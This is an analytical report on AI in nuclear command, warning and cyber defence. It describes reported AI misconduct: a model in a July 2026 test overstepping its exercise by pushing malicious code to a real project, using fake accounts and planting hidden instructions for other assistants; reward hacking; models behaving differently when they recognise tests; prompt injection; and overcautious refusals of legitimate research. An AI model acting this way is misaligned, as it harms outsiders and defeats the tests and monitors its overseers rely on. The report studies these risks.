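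The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries had meant millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very small error rate would lead to some friendly-fire tragedies. A nuclear warning system has the same problem because it monitors continuously for an event that almost never happens.

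Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how ordinary people respond to such advice in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied how they described the adviser's reliability and asked participants how much they knew about AI.

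Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust its suggestions. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course might make some of them worse at judging an AI's advice. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with no lives at stake. A warning officer has training and colleagues to consult, but also much more reason to fear ignoring a correct alert.

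Automation bias can weaken human control even when a promise to keep people in control is formally kept. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the person meant to make the decision may end up only watching the AI's decisions. Erskine and Miller think that language models increase the danger because people mistake fluent text for careful judgement. They also argue that these models only imitate reasoning, which many AI researchers would dispute. The risk exists either way, because a system that reasons well can still be wrong, and people may find it harder to question an error from a system with a good record.

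### What a missile alert is worth

An officer deciding how much to trust an alert should consider how rare attacks are as well as how reliable the sensor is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once every 100,000 days, or about once every 274 years. If this sensor reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 per cent.

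Over 10 billion days, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false.

If a second sensor is independent of the first, a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. If both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99.9 per cent.

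Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same AI software, which interprets it before an officer sees the result. If the software makes both sensors appear to show an attack only once in a million days, the chance that a double alert is real still falls from 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent.

| What reports an attack | Real attacks reported in 10 billion days | False reports in 10 billion days | Chance that a report is real |
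|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors together | 980 | 1 | About 99.9% |
| Two sensors together, with a shared AI layer | 980 | 10,000 | About 9% |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is real as *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm. For two independent sensors, *d*² and *f*² replace *d* and *f*. The shared software adds an error rate of 1 in a million to *f*². That rate is a tenth of each sensor's, but 10,000 times the rate at which two independent sensors would both give a false alarm. Better sensors would barely help, because nearly all the false double alerts come from the software.

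The chance that an alert is real also depends on the political situation. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 per day, a single alert would be right about 91 per cent of the time, and a double alert through the shared software about 99 per cent. Knowing whether there is a crisis is therefore as valuable to an officer as another sensor. But if an AI's analysis of intelligence has wrongly convinced officials that an attack is likely, they may treat an alert with a 1 per cent chance of being real as if it had a 91 per cent chance.

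Real error rates are secret. In the American record of false alarms, ambiguous detections occur far more often than once every 274 years, so the example fits only the few alerts that the first checks would not rule out. It also assumes that the software fails at random. An enemy who found the flaw could choose when to trigger it, perhaps during a crisis, when people would be most inclined to believe the alert.

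### False confidence

Shanahan worries most that AI across nuclear command and the systems around it will give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Small errors could spread as one program's output becomes another's input. By the time a conclusion reaches the president, several reports may appear to confirm one another although they all rest on the same mistake. In the warning example, officers would in effect be relying on one piece of software while believing they had two independent sensors.

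Shared software can affect a nuclear decision even when it is not part of the nuclear system. Shanahan's examples are Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse images, and language models that staff use to define a problem or analyse a mission. An analyst might use one of these for an ordinary report on troop movements, and a nuclear planner might later rely on that report without knowing how the analyst produced it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

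Disclosing the use of AI would help staff who have hours or days to check an assessment. It would be much less useful to a president who has only a few minutes because, as Shanahan recognises, there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Officials would need to trace which reports share sources beforehand. They could then tell the president that two reports rest on the same analysis, which is more useful than labelling both as AI-assisted.

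*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a related problem among the advisers, which it calls algorithmic monoculture. When people rely on the same models, their thinking becomes less varied, and one of them is less likely to notice what the models cannot detect. An emergency conference brings in several officers partly to get separate judgements. If each has read a summary from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

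AI could also affect decisions before anyone launches a missile. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the Pentagon is adding AI to the systems it uses to predict launches and to find the equipment it would need to disable to prevent them, an approach called "left of launch". The article strongly criticizes this, mainly on the grounds that such predictions will encourage pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces. The concern is plausible because a predicted launch is harder to disprove than a detected one. If a radar shows nothing, a missile has probably not been fired, but an enemy could still be planning to fire one tomorrow.

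The argument that AI could give people in nuclear command false confidence rests so far on reasoning and on experience elsewhere. Agahi cites the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. In a case like this, it is hard to separate the software's errors from errors in the intelligence that people gave it, but the same difficulty would arise in a nuclear crisis, with less time to resolve it.

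### How language models behave in simulated crises

Staff can ask language models what to do as well as what is happening. Early tests of language models in simulated conflicts used versions that are now old. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

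In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

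At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the option it had chosen.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a stated deadline and in every game with one. This matters because a president deciding whether to launch on warning also faces a deadline. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

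*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of which asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models were advising North Korea and 10 per cent when they were advising the United States. This gap might reflect a bias or real differences in the countries' strategies.

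The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent and Gemini the most, but Gemini also recommended nuclear use most often.

Users can reduce escalation fairly easily, at least in one small model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera study with Mistral-7B, which played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Their changes included lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

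| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Just under 6 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare and disappeared with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

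### What the simulations show about real advice

These experiments are poor evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. Payne's models were playing to win a game, with no staff to consult and no real population at risk. Payne calls their use of nuclear weapons high by historical standards, but historical leaders faced real consequences. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody can say whether 8 or 23 per cent is too high. Their multiple-choice format also left out things a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or contacting the enemy privately. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, though most of the alternatives they gave were close to one of the original options.

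The experiments are better evidence that small changes in a question can change the answer. In the benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4. Most of the other models did not change significantly. Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a few words can also make a model more cautious. A hurried or hawkish planner may therefore phrase a question in a way that makes a model more aggressive without meaning to.

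People could also exploit a model whose answers vary between runs. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, a planner who asks once will probably see a different recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing the threat at least once. Someone who already favours the threat could then present that answer as the AI's advice. Averaging many runs or lowering the temperature would prevent this, but the advice could still be wrong.

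The uses that Strategic Command has described also differ from those in the simulations. Cotton wanted help finding relevant data, tracking forces and preparing options for a plan that the president had already outlined. A model could do these jobs well even if it performed badly in a simulated nuclear crisis. It could also do harm without recommending anything aggressive, for example by leaving a limited option out of a list or by misreporting which bombers were ready.

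The military might also use a system very different from the ones researchers tested, with its own instructions, documents and tools, and companies have released stronger models since these studies. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system and studying whether its answers change what people decide. The effect on people's decisions matters more for nuclear command, but none of these three studies put a model's advice in front of a human decision-maker. They show what models recommend but not how much that advice would influence an officer or a president.

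### The case that AI buys leaders time

Supporters of AI in warning and planning can reasonably answer that the arrangement is already dangerous without it. People have to interpret large amounts of data in a few minutes, and tired or frightened staff make mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists, which also warns about automation bias, thinks that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. Agahi adds that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or identify a strange reading as the result of a faulty sensor.

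If software let the warning teams and the officers preparing the briefing finish two minutes sooner, the president would have nine minutes instead of the seven in Blair's schedule, a gain of nearly 30 per cent. But software cannot make the ground radars detect the missiles earlier, so some of the extra time might pass before the radars could confirm or disprove the attack.

Faster planning might be more valuable than faster warning. If a president disliked the prepared options and planners could design a limited response in minutes, restraint might look more practical. But lawyers and commanders would still have to review the plan, and they might feel pressure to match the software's speed.

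The time saved also might not go to the president. Staff might use it to add more analysis, or commanders might come to expect faster decisions. Correll has said that AI lets his staff speed up their decisions relative to adversaries, and in August 2026 he warned that adversaries could use AI in ways that shorten decision times and increase the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. If each side uses AI to act sooner, both could have less time than before.

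In the same warning example, AI software that made a single sensor's false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that an alert was real from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. But if it did so by discarding doubtful detections, it might also reduce the share of attacks detected from 99 to 90 per cent, and a commander responsible for the "always" half of the always/never rule would probably refuse that trade. The software could instead leave every detection on the screen and mark the doubtful ones. Officers would have more to read, but they could check the marks against the original data, and a mistake by the software would not hide a real attack.

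## What a military would need to see before trusting an AI with nuclear systems

A commander considering software that marks doubtful missile detections needs to know more than how often the marks are right. The software could fail in four separate ways:

- It may not work well enough, and miss real missiles or flag harmless objects.
- It may be capable but pursue something its operators do not intend, for example by hiding a fault so that it passes an inspection.
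- An enemy may corrupt it by tampering with its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.
- The company that made it may forbid or block a use that the military wants.

A military would need separate evidence that the software works and that no enemy has sabotaged it. A year of accurate results is good evidence that it works, but an enemy could still have planted a flaw to use in a war.

### Nuclear surety and certification

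The United States already approves nuclear equipment under strict standards for nuclear surety, its term for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper control. The Defense Department's standards call for positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without a valid order, arming or launch by mistake, and security failures such as theft. These standards mostly serve the "never" half of the always/never rule.

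Since 1968, the design standard for American warheads has also limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

Engineers could check this without burning a million warheads because they used simple parts whose behaviour they could predict from physics. A "strong link" blocks the electricity that would fire the detonators until it receives a particular signal. A "weak link" is a part that the firing circuit needs and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link. In a fire, the weak link should fail first, disabling the weapon before the strong link can let electricity through. Engineers can heat samples of both parts, measure when they fail and calculate the remaining risk.

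The US Air Force also certifies the aircraft, handling equipment and software that it uses with nuclear weapons. It keeps a list of what it has certified and reviews an item again when someone changes it. For the most critical software, a separate organisation examines the code for anything that could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch.

This approach works well for a simple coded lock but poorly for a large language model. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and an inspector cannot tell from them what the model will do with an unfamiliar input. Retraining a model to fix one fault can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so a certificate for the earlier version is weak evidence that the retrained one is safe.

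Updates are the easier problem, because a military can freeze one version of the model and run it on its own computers. The frozen model would slowly get worse at spotting intruders as their methods changed, but inspectors would know which model they were judging. They still could not work out how it reaches its conclusions by examining it, so they may do better to certify the parts around it. If the model receives network data through a device that physically carries signals in only one direction, inspectors can check the device without understanding the model. They would then know that the model could not use that connection to change anything on the network, though its advice could still be wrong.

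### The standard that the existing system meets

Nuclear communications do not have to meet the standard set for warheads. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 Strategic Command instruction on testing, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The measure covers the period from the message's transmission to the weapon's release. Where feasible, flight tests begin with a practice launch message, so that they test the people and radios as well as the missile.

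For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, Strategic Command treats 99 per cent connectivity over a year as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. It can tolerate one failure in 100 because there are other ways to send the order.

A military could test an AI the same way, by adding it to the practice chain and counting the messages that arrive late or not at all. But Hayes points out that the instruction has no measures for the reliability of AI algorithms or for operations under cyberattack. It also suits the "always" half of the rule better than the "never" half. Its formula for the chance that a weapon reaches its target assumes that someone issued a valid order and that the crews received it. The armed services measure the reliability of command procedures separately, each by its own method, so the formula gives no figure for the whole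 chain. Hayes thinks this could make commanders and presidents too confident that a nuclear operation would go as planned.

Requiring a full explanation of an AI before trusting it would set a higher standard than the present nuclear command and control system meets. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. He also said he could not really explain why, since engineers had built the system 50 years earlier along many different paths. Officers trust it largely because it has worked for a long time, and a new AI would have no such record.

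### What officers say about trusting machines

Surveys of military personnel can show whether they are likely to use a machine, though not whether it is reliable. In *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones* (2017), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported on surveys and interviews with more than 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. Many preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, especially when friendly troops were close to the enemy. Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so distrust of an autonomous machine might well be stronger.

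Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Lushenko's *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023) describes a "trust paradox" in which officers could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. One likely reason is that they expected rivals to adopt such weapons anyway. If so, a military's decision to buy an AI system is poor evidence that its officers consider it safe.

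Neither survey sampled nuclear crews or warning teams, and both concerned weapons. An officer who distrusts an armed drone may not object to a program that reads network logs. Automation bias could make too much trust as harmful as too little. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes testing AI together with its human operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It suggests that the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command run the tests, with advice from the agency that maintains the warheads.

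### How many tests would be enough

Engineers can't calculate a learned model's failure rate from physics as they can for a weak link, so they have to estimate it from trials. Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of trials and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

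(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Existing standard with that rate |
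|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | About 75 | Lowest acceptable connectivity for the airborne launch-control link |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Fully satisfactory connectivity for the same link |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | Nuclear explosion in a warhead accident |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | Nuclear explosion over a warhead's life in normal conditions |

If one trial fails, the program would need more trials, about 4.7 million, to show a failure rate below one in a million. The rule also applies to lengths of time. Hyten's 27 months without losing contact are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 losses a year, so that record alone does not establish very much.

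If each trial took a minute, 1,000 computers could run 3 million trials in 50 hours. Making the trials independent and realistic is harder. Engineers could generate 10,000 variations on each of 300 recorded satellite detections, but if the software fails on a kind of reflection missing from those 300, the flaw might not appear in any of the 3 million trials.

Running the program alongside the live system would give it real inputs without letting it change anything. At 1,000 alerts a day, it would take about eight years to handle 3 million, and its operators would probably want to update it long before then. After a substantial update, they could not simply carry the old count over to the new version.

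The rule of three also does not cover deliberate attacks. If one in a billion patterns of network traffic fools the program, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an intruder who finds it can use it every time.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result. Training may have rewarded extra caution in situations that look like tests, so a model can behave this way without having a secret plan.

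This weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, but mistakes a fraction *r* of tests for real use. If its failure rate in real use is *f*, it will fail in only *r* × *f* of the tests. After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on *f* is therefore 3/(*rn*) instead of 3/*n*. If the model mistakes one test in 100 for real use, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 300 million clean trials, and if it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

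Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people.

This problem hardly arises for a small program that has learned only to classify infrared images, because it has no general knowledge of what a test is. A language model that watches a network is harder to test, but if it only reads and reports, engineers could replay recorded live data, which should look the same to it as real use. An agent that acts is harder still to test, because it needs a simulated network that responds convincingly to everything it tries.

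### The July 2026 incident

The best current evidence on whether capable models stay within their instructions comes from a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, exercises in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

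In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed this run with a simulated internet. To the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section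 telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers think Mythos 5's reasoning was a kind of motivated reasoning, because its mistakes always favoured carrying on. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

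They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The reasons in the last column come from what the models wrote as they worked through the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
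| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found the attack too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

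Even without that doubt, there were far too few runs for nuclear purposes. A rate of 0.3 per cent suggests about 300 runs for Mythos 5.1. If Opus 5.5 had as many, its clean record would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million standard.

### What the incident implies for a defensive system

The incident is weak evidence about a program that reads network logs and alerts an analyst, because such a program does not spend hours trying to break into something and can do its job with read-only access. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its first account of the incident, cautioned that the events were few, the conditions were very specific, and nobody knew how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

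The incident is more relevant to an agent that searches an offline copy of nuclear communications software for flaws. This is only level 1 access, but the work resembles the British exercise, and its safety depends on the copy really being offline. Anthropic found four other incidents in its own testing in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left the connection open.

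Anthropic admitted in its assessment of those incidents that its pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this severe. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to avoid oversight. They were reckless in pursuing their assigned task. That is less alarming than a hostile AI, but a reckless agent with write access to a nuclear network could still cut off a submarine while trying to remove an intruder.

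Anthropic's earlier monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious of its four incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. New monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. A military would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent's own account of why an action is safe.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), however, found no confirmed case in which any of four frontier models sabotaged research. This is consistent with the July incident, because sabotaging one's employer is different from attacking outsiders to finish a job. A good result on one kind of failure is weak evidence about another, so a military would have to test for each kind it cares about.

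### Cheating rates and the doubts of laboratory staff

Cheating is a milder but more common failure. In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported it in all of the institute's capability tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. A defensive agent might edit a fault detector so that it stopped reporting a fault, and the engineers would then think a broken link was working.

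Cheating rates vary widely between AI models, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published rates for many models in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

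Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat every day. At 0.8 per cent, an agent with 1,000 chances a day would cheat about eight times. But Gray Swan's scenarios did not involve nuclear maintenance, and an agent with narrow permissions and an independent check on its repairs would have fewer chances to cheat and less to gain from it. The rates are much more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular defensive system would fail.

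Evidence about the strongest models is more worrying but much less precise. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two main concerns: training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests and get around restrictions, and models increasingly conceal their reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, sources described tests in which the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to control.

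These employees know the models better than any outsider, and the companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back. But the employees are unnamed, and the report gives no failure rates or details for judging a particular system. The employees were also talking about general models more powerful than any on sale. A military that wants a model to monitor logs doesn't need the most powerful one, and these doubts are a good reason to choose a smaller one. The choice is harder for finding deeply hidden software flaws, because the models that do this best may also be the hardest to control.

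### Whether an enemy could corrupt it

Even if a model does exactly what its operators intend, an attacker can still turn it against them. The Federation of American Scientists lists several ways to do this: poisoning the training data, hiding a backdoor in the code, and feeding the finished model inputs that hijack it or distort its results. The Federation wants testers to imitate such attacks and watch how both the AI and its human operators respond.

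Prompt injection is especially hard to avoid in network defence, because a model that looks for intruders has to read what they write. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a file name, and the model treats them as instructions from its operators. Mythos 5 tried this method on other AI assistants in July.

In Gray Swan's tests, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time against the two most resistant models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4. They succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against the least resistant, an open model from Nvidia. Even 2.3 per cent is high for a system that a foreign intelligence service would attack for years. If an enemy could try 30 different situations, each with an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50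 per cent. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers were becoming more sophisticated.

Even with read-only access, a hijacked monitor could fail to report an intruder or flood the analysts with false alerts. Analysts could keep their older detection software running alongside it, so an intruder would have to defeat both.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A military also has to know whether its supplier will let it use the system. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over this. Anthropic did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its restrictions. Gizmodo's *I Never Would’ve Guessed the Skynet Problem Would Come* describes his threats to label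 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the government had never done to an American company, and possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

One of their arguments was about a nuclear attack. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had asked Anthropic whether they could use Claude to help defend the country against incoming nuclear missiles. An unnamed official summarised the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "You could call us, and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied this account and told the Post that it had already agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. The story is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have allowed, because the official was paraphrasing Amodei and no transcript is public.

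Amodei publicly argued that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving its reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who spoke most openly for the Pentagon, accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the armed forces and of putting the nation's safety at risk. He wrote that the military would always obey the law but would not bend to the whims of a company.

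Both had a reasonable point. A company that knows its model is unreliable should not have to supply it for uses where mistakes could kill people. But a commander can't rely on a warning system if its supplier might withdraw permission during a crisis, and elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country defends itself.

The deadline passed without an agreement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

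A government can cut off access to a model, just as a company can. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 in June. By the end of the month the government had lifted the controls, a limited group of approved American organisations had access again, and Anthropic was working with officials to widen it. That risk matters to a state such as Britain, which might want to use an American model to protect its own nuclear networks.

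A military can reduce this dependence by keeping a copy of the model on its own computers, under a contract that prevents the supplier from switching it off or changing it. The model's training may still restrict what it will do. Souly and colleagues found that two Claude models often refused legitimate safety research tasks, although nobody had forbidden the work. A model might similarly refuse to examine launch software because the request looked dangerous. Testers would have to look for such refusals beforehand. The two sides would also have to agree on permitted uses in peacetime, because calling the supplier during a crisis would use up some of the seven minutes that Blair's schedule gives the president.

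## What AI could do to defend nuclear systems, and the access each task needs

How much evidence a military needs before it trusts an AI depends on the job, and most of the work of defending nuclear systems does not involve deciding whether to fire. Defenders must find flaws in a radio terminal's software, check that a replacement circuit board is genuine, and notice when a stranger uses a contractor's password. AI could help with all of these tasks, in some cases without any connection to a live system.

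### The threats

Modernisation is making some kinds of intrusion easier. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion maintaining and replacing parts of NC3 between 2025 and 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that may be unproven in wartime conditions.

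An intruder could do serious harm without forging a launch order. Cortino and Murphy think AI-enabled attacks could disrupt orders or sensor data and cause confusion. Interference with a minor subsystem might also be mistaken for preparation for a larger attack, and possibly blamed on the wrong country. American officials have said that an attack on NC3 during a conflict would be highly escalatory, so blaming the wrong country could be as dangerous as the intrusion.

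An attacker who cannot get into a network may be able to tamper with a part before the military buys it. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 attack in which Hezbollah members' pagers and walkie-talkies blew up because someone had hidden explosives in them. A tampered part in a radio used for nuclear command and control could do damage without explosives, by failing at a critical moment.

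Attackers can also interfere without breaking in. They might send false signals to a radar, or jam a radio link with noise to block an order. American intelligence agencies have described Russian and Chinese weapons in development that could disrupt or destroy satellites.

Insiders are harder to guard against. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts, point out that a smartphone may exchange as many as 200 pieces of data with a phone mast, and that some of this data ends up for sale. An adversary could use AI to identify people with nuclear duties from this data, then send each one a tailored threat or lie. Their employer might never know, because the messages would arrive on private phones.

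Thieves or saboteurs may also attack the places where states keep weapons and nuclear material. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Fences and guards designed to stop people on foot do little to stop drones.

### What official audits have found

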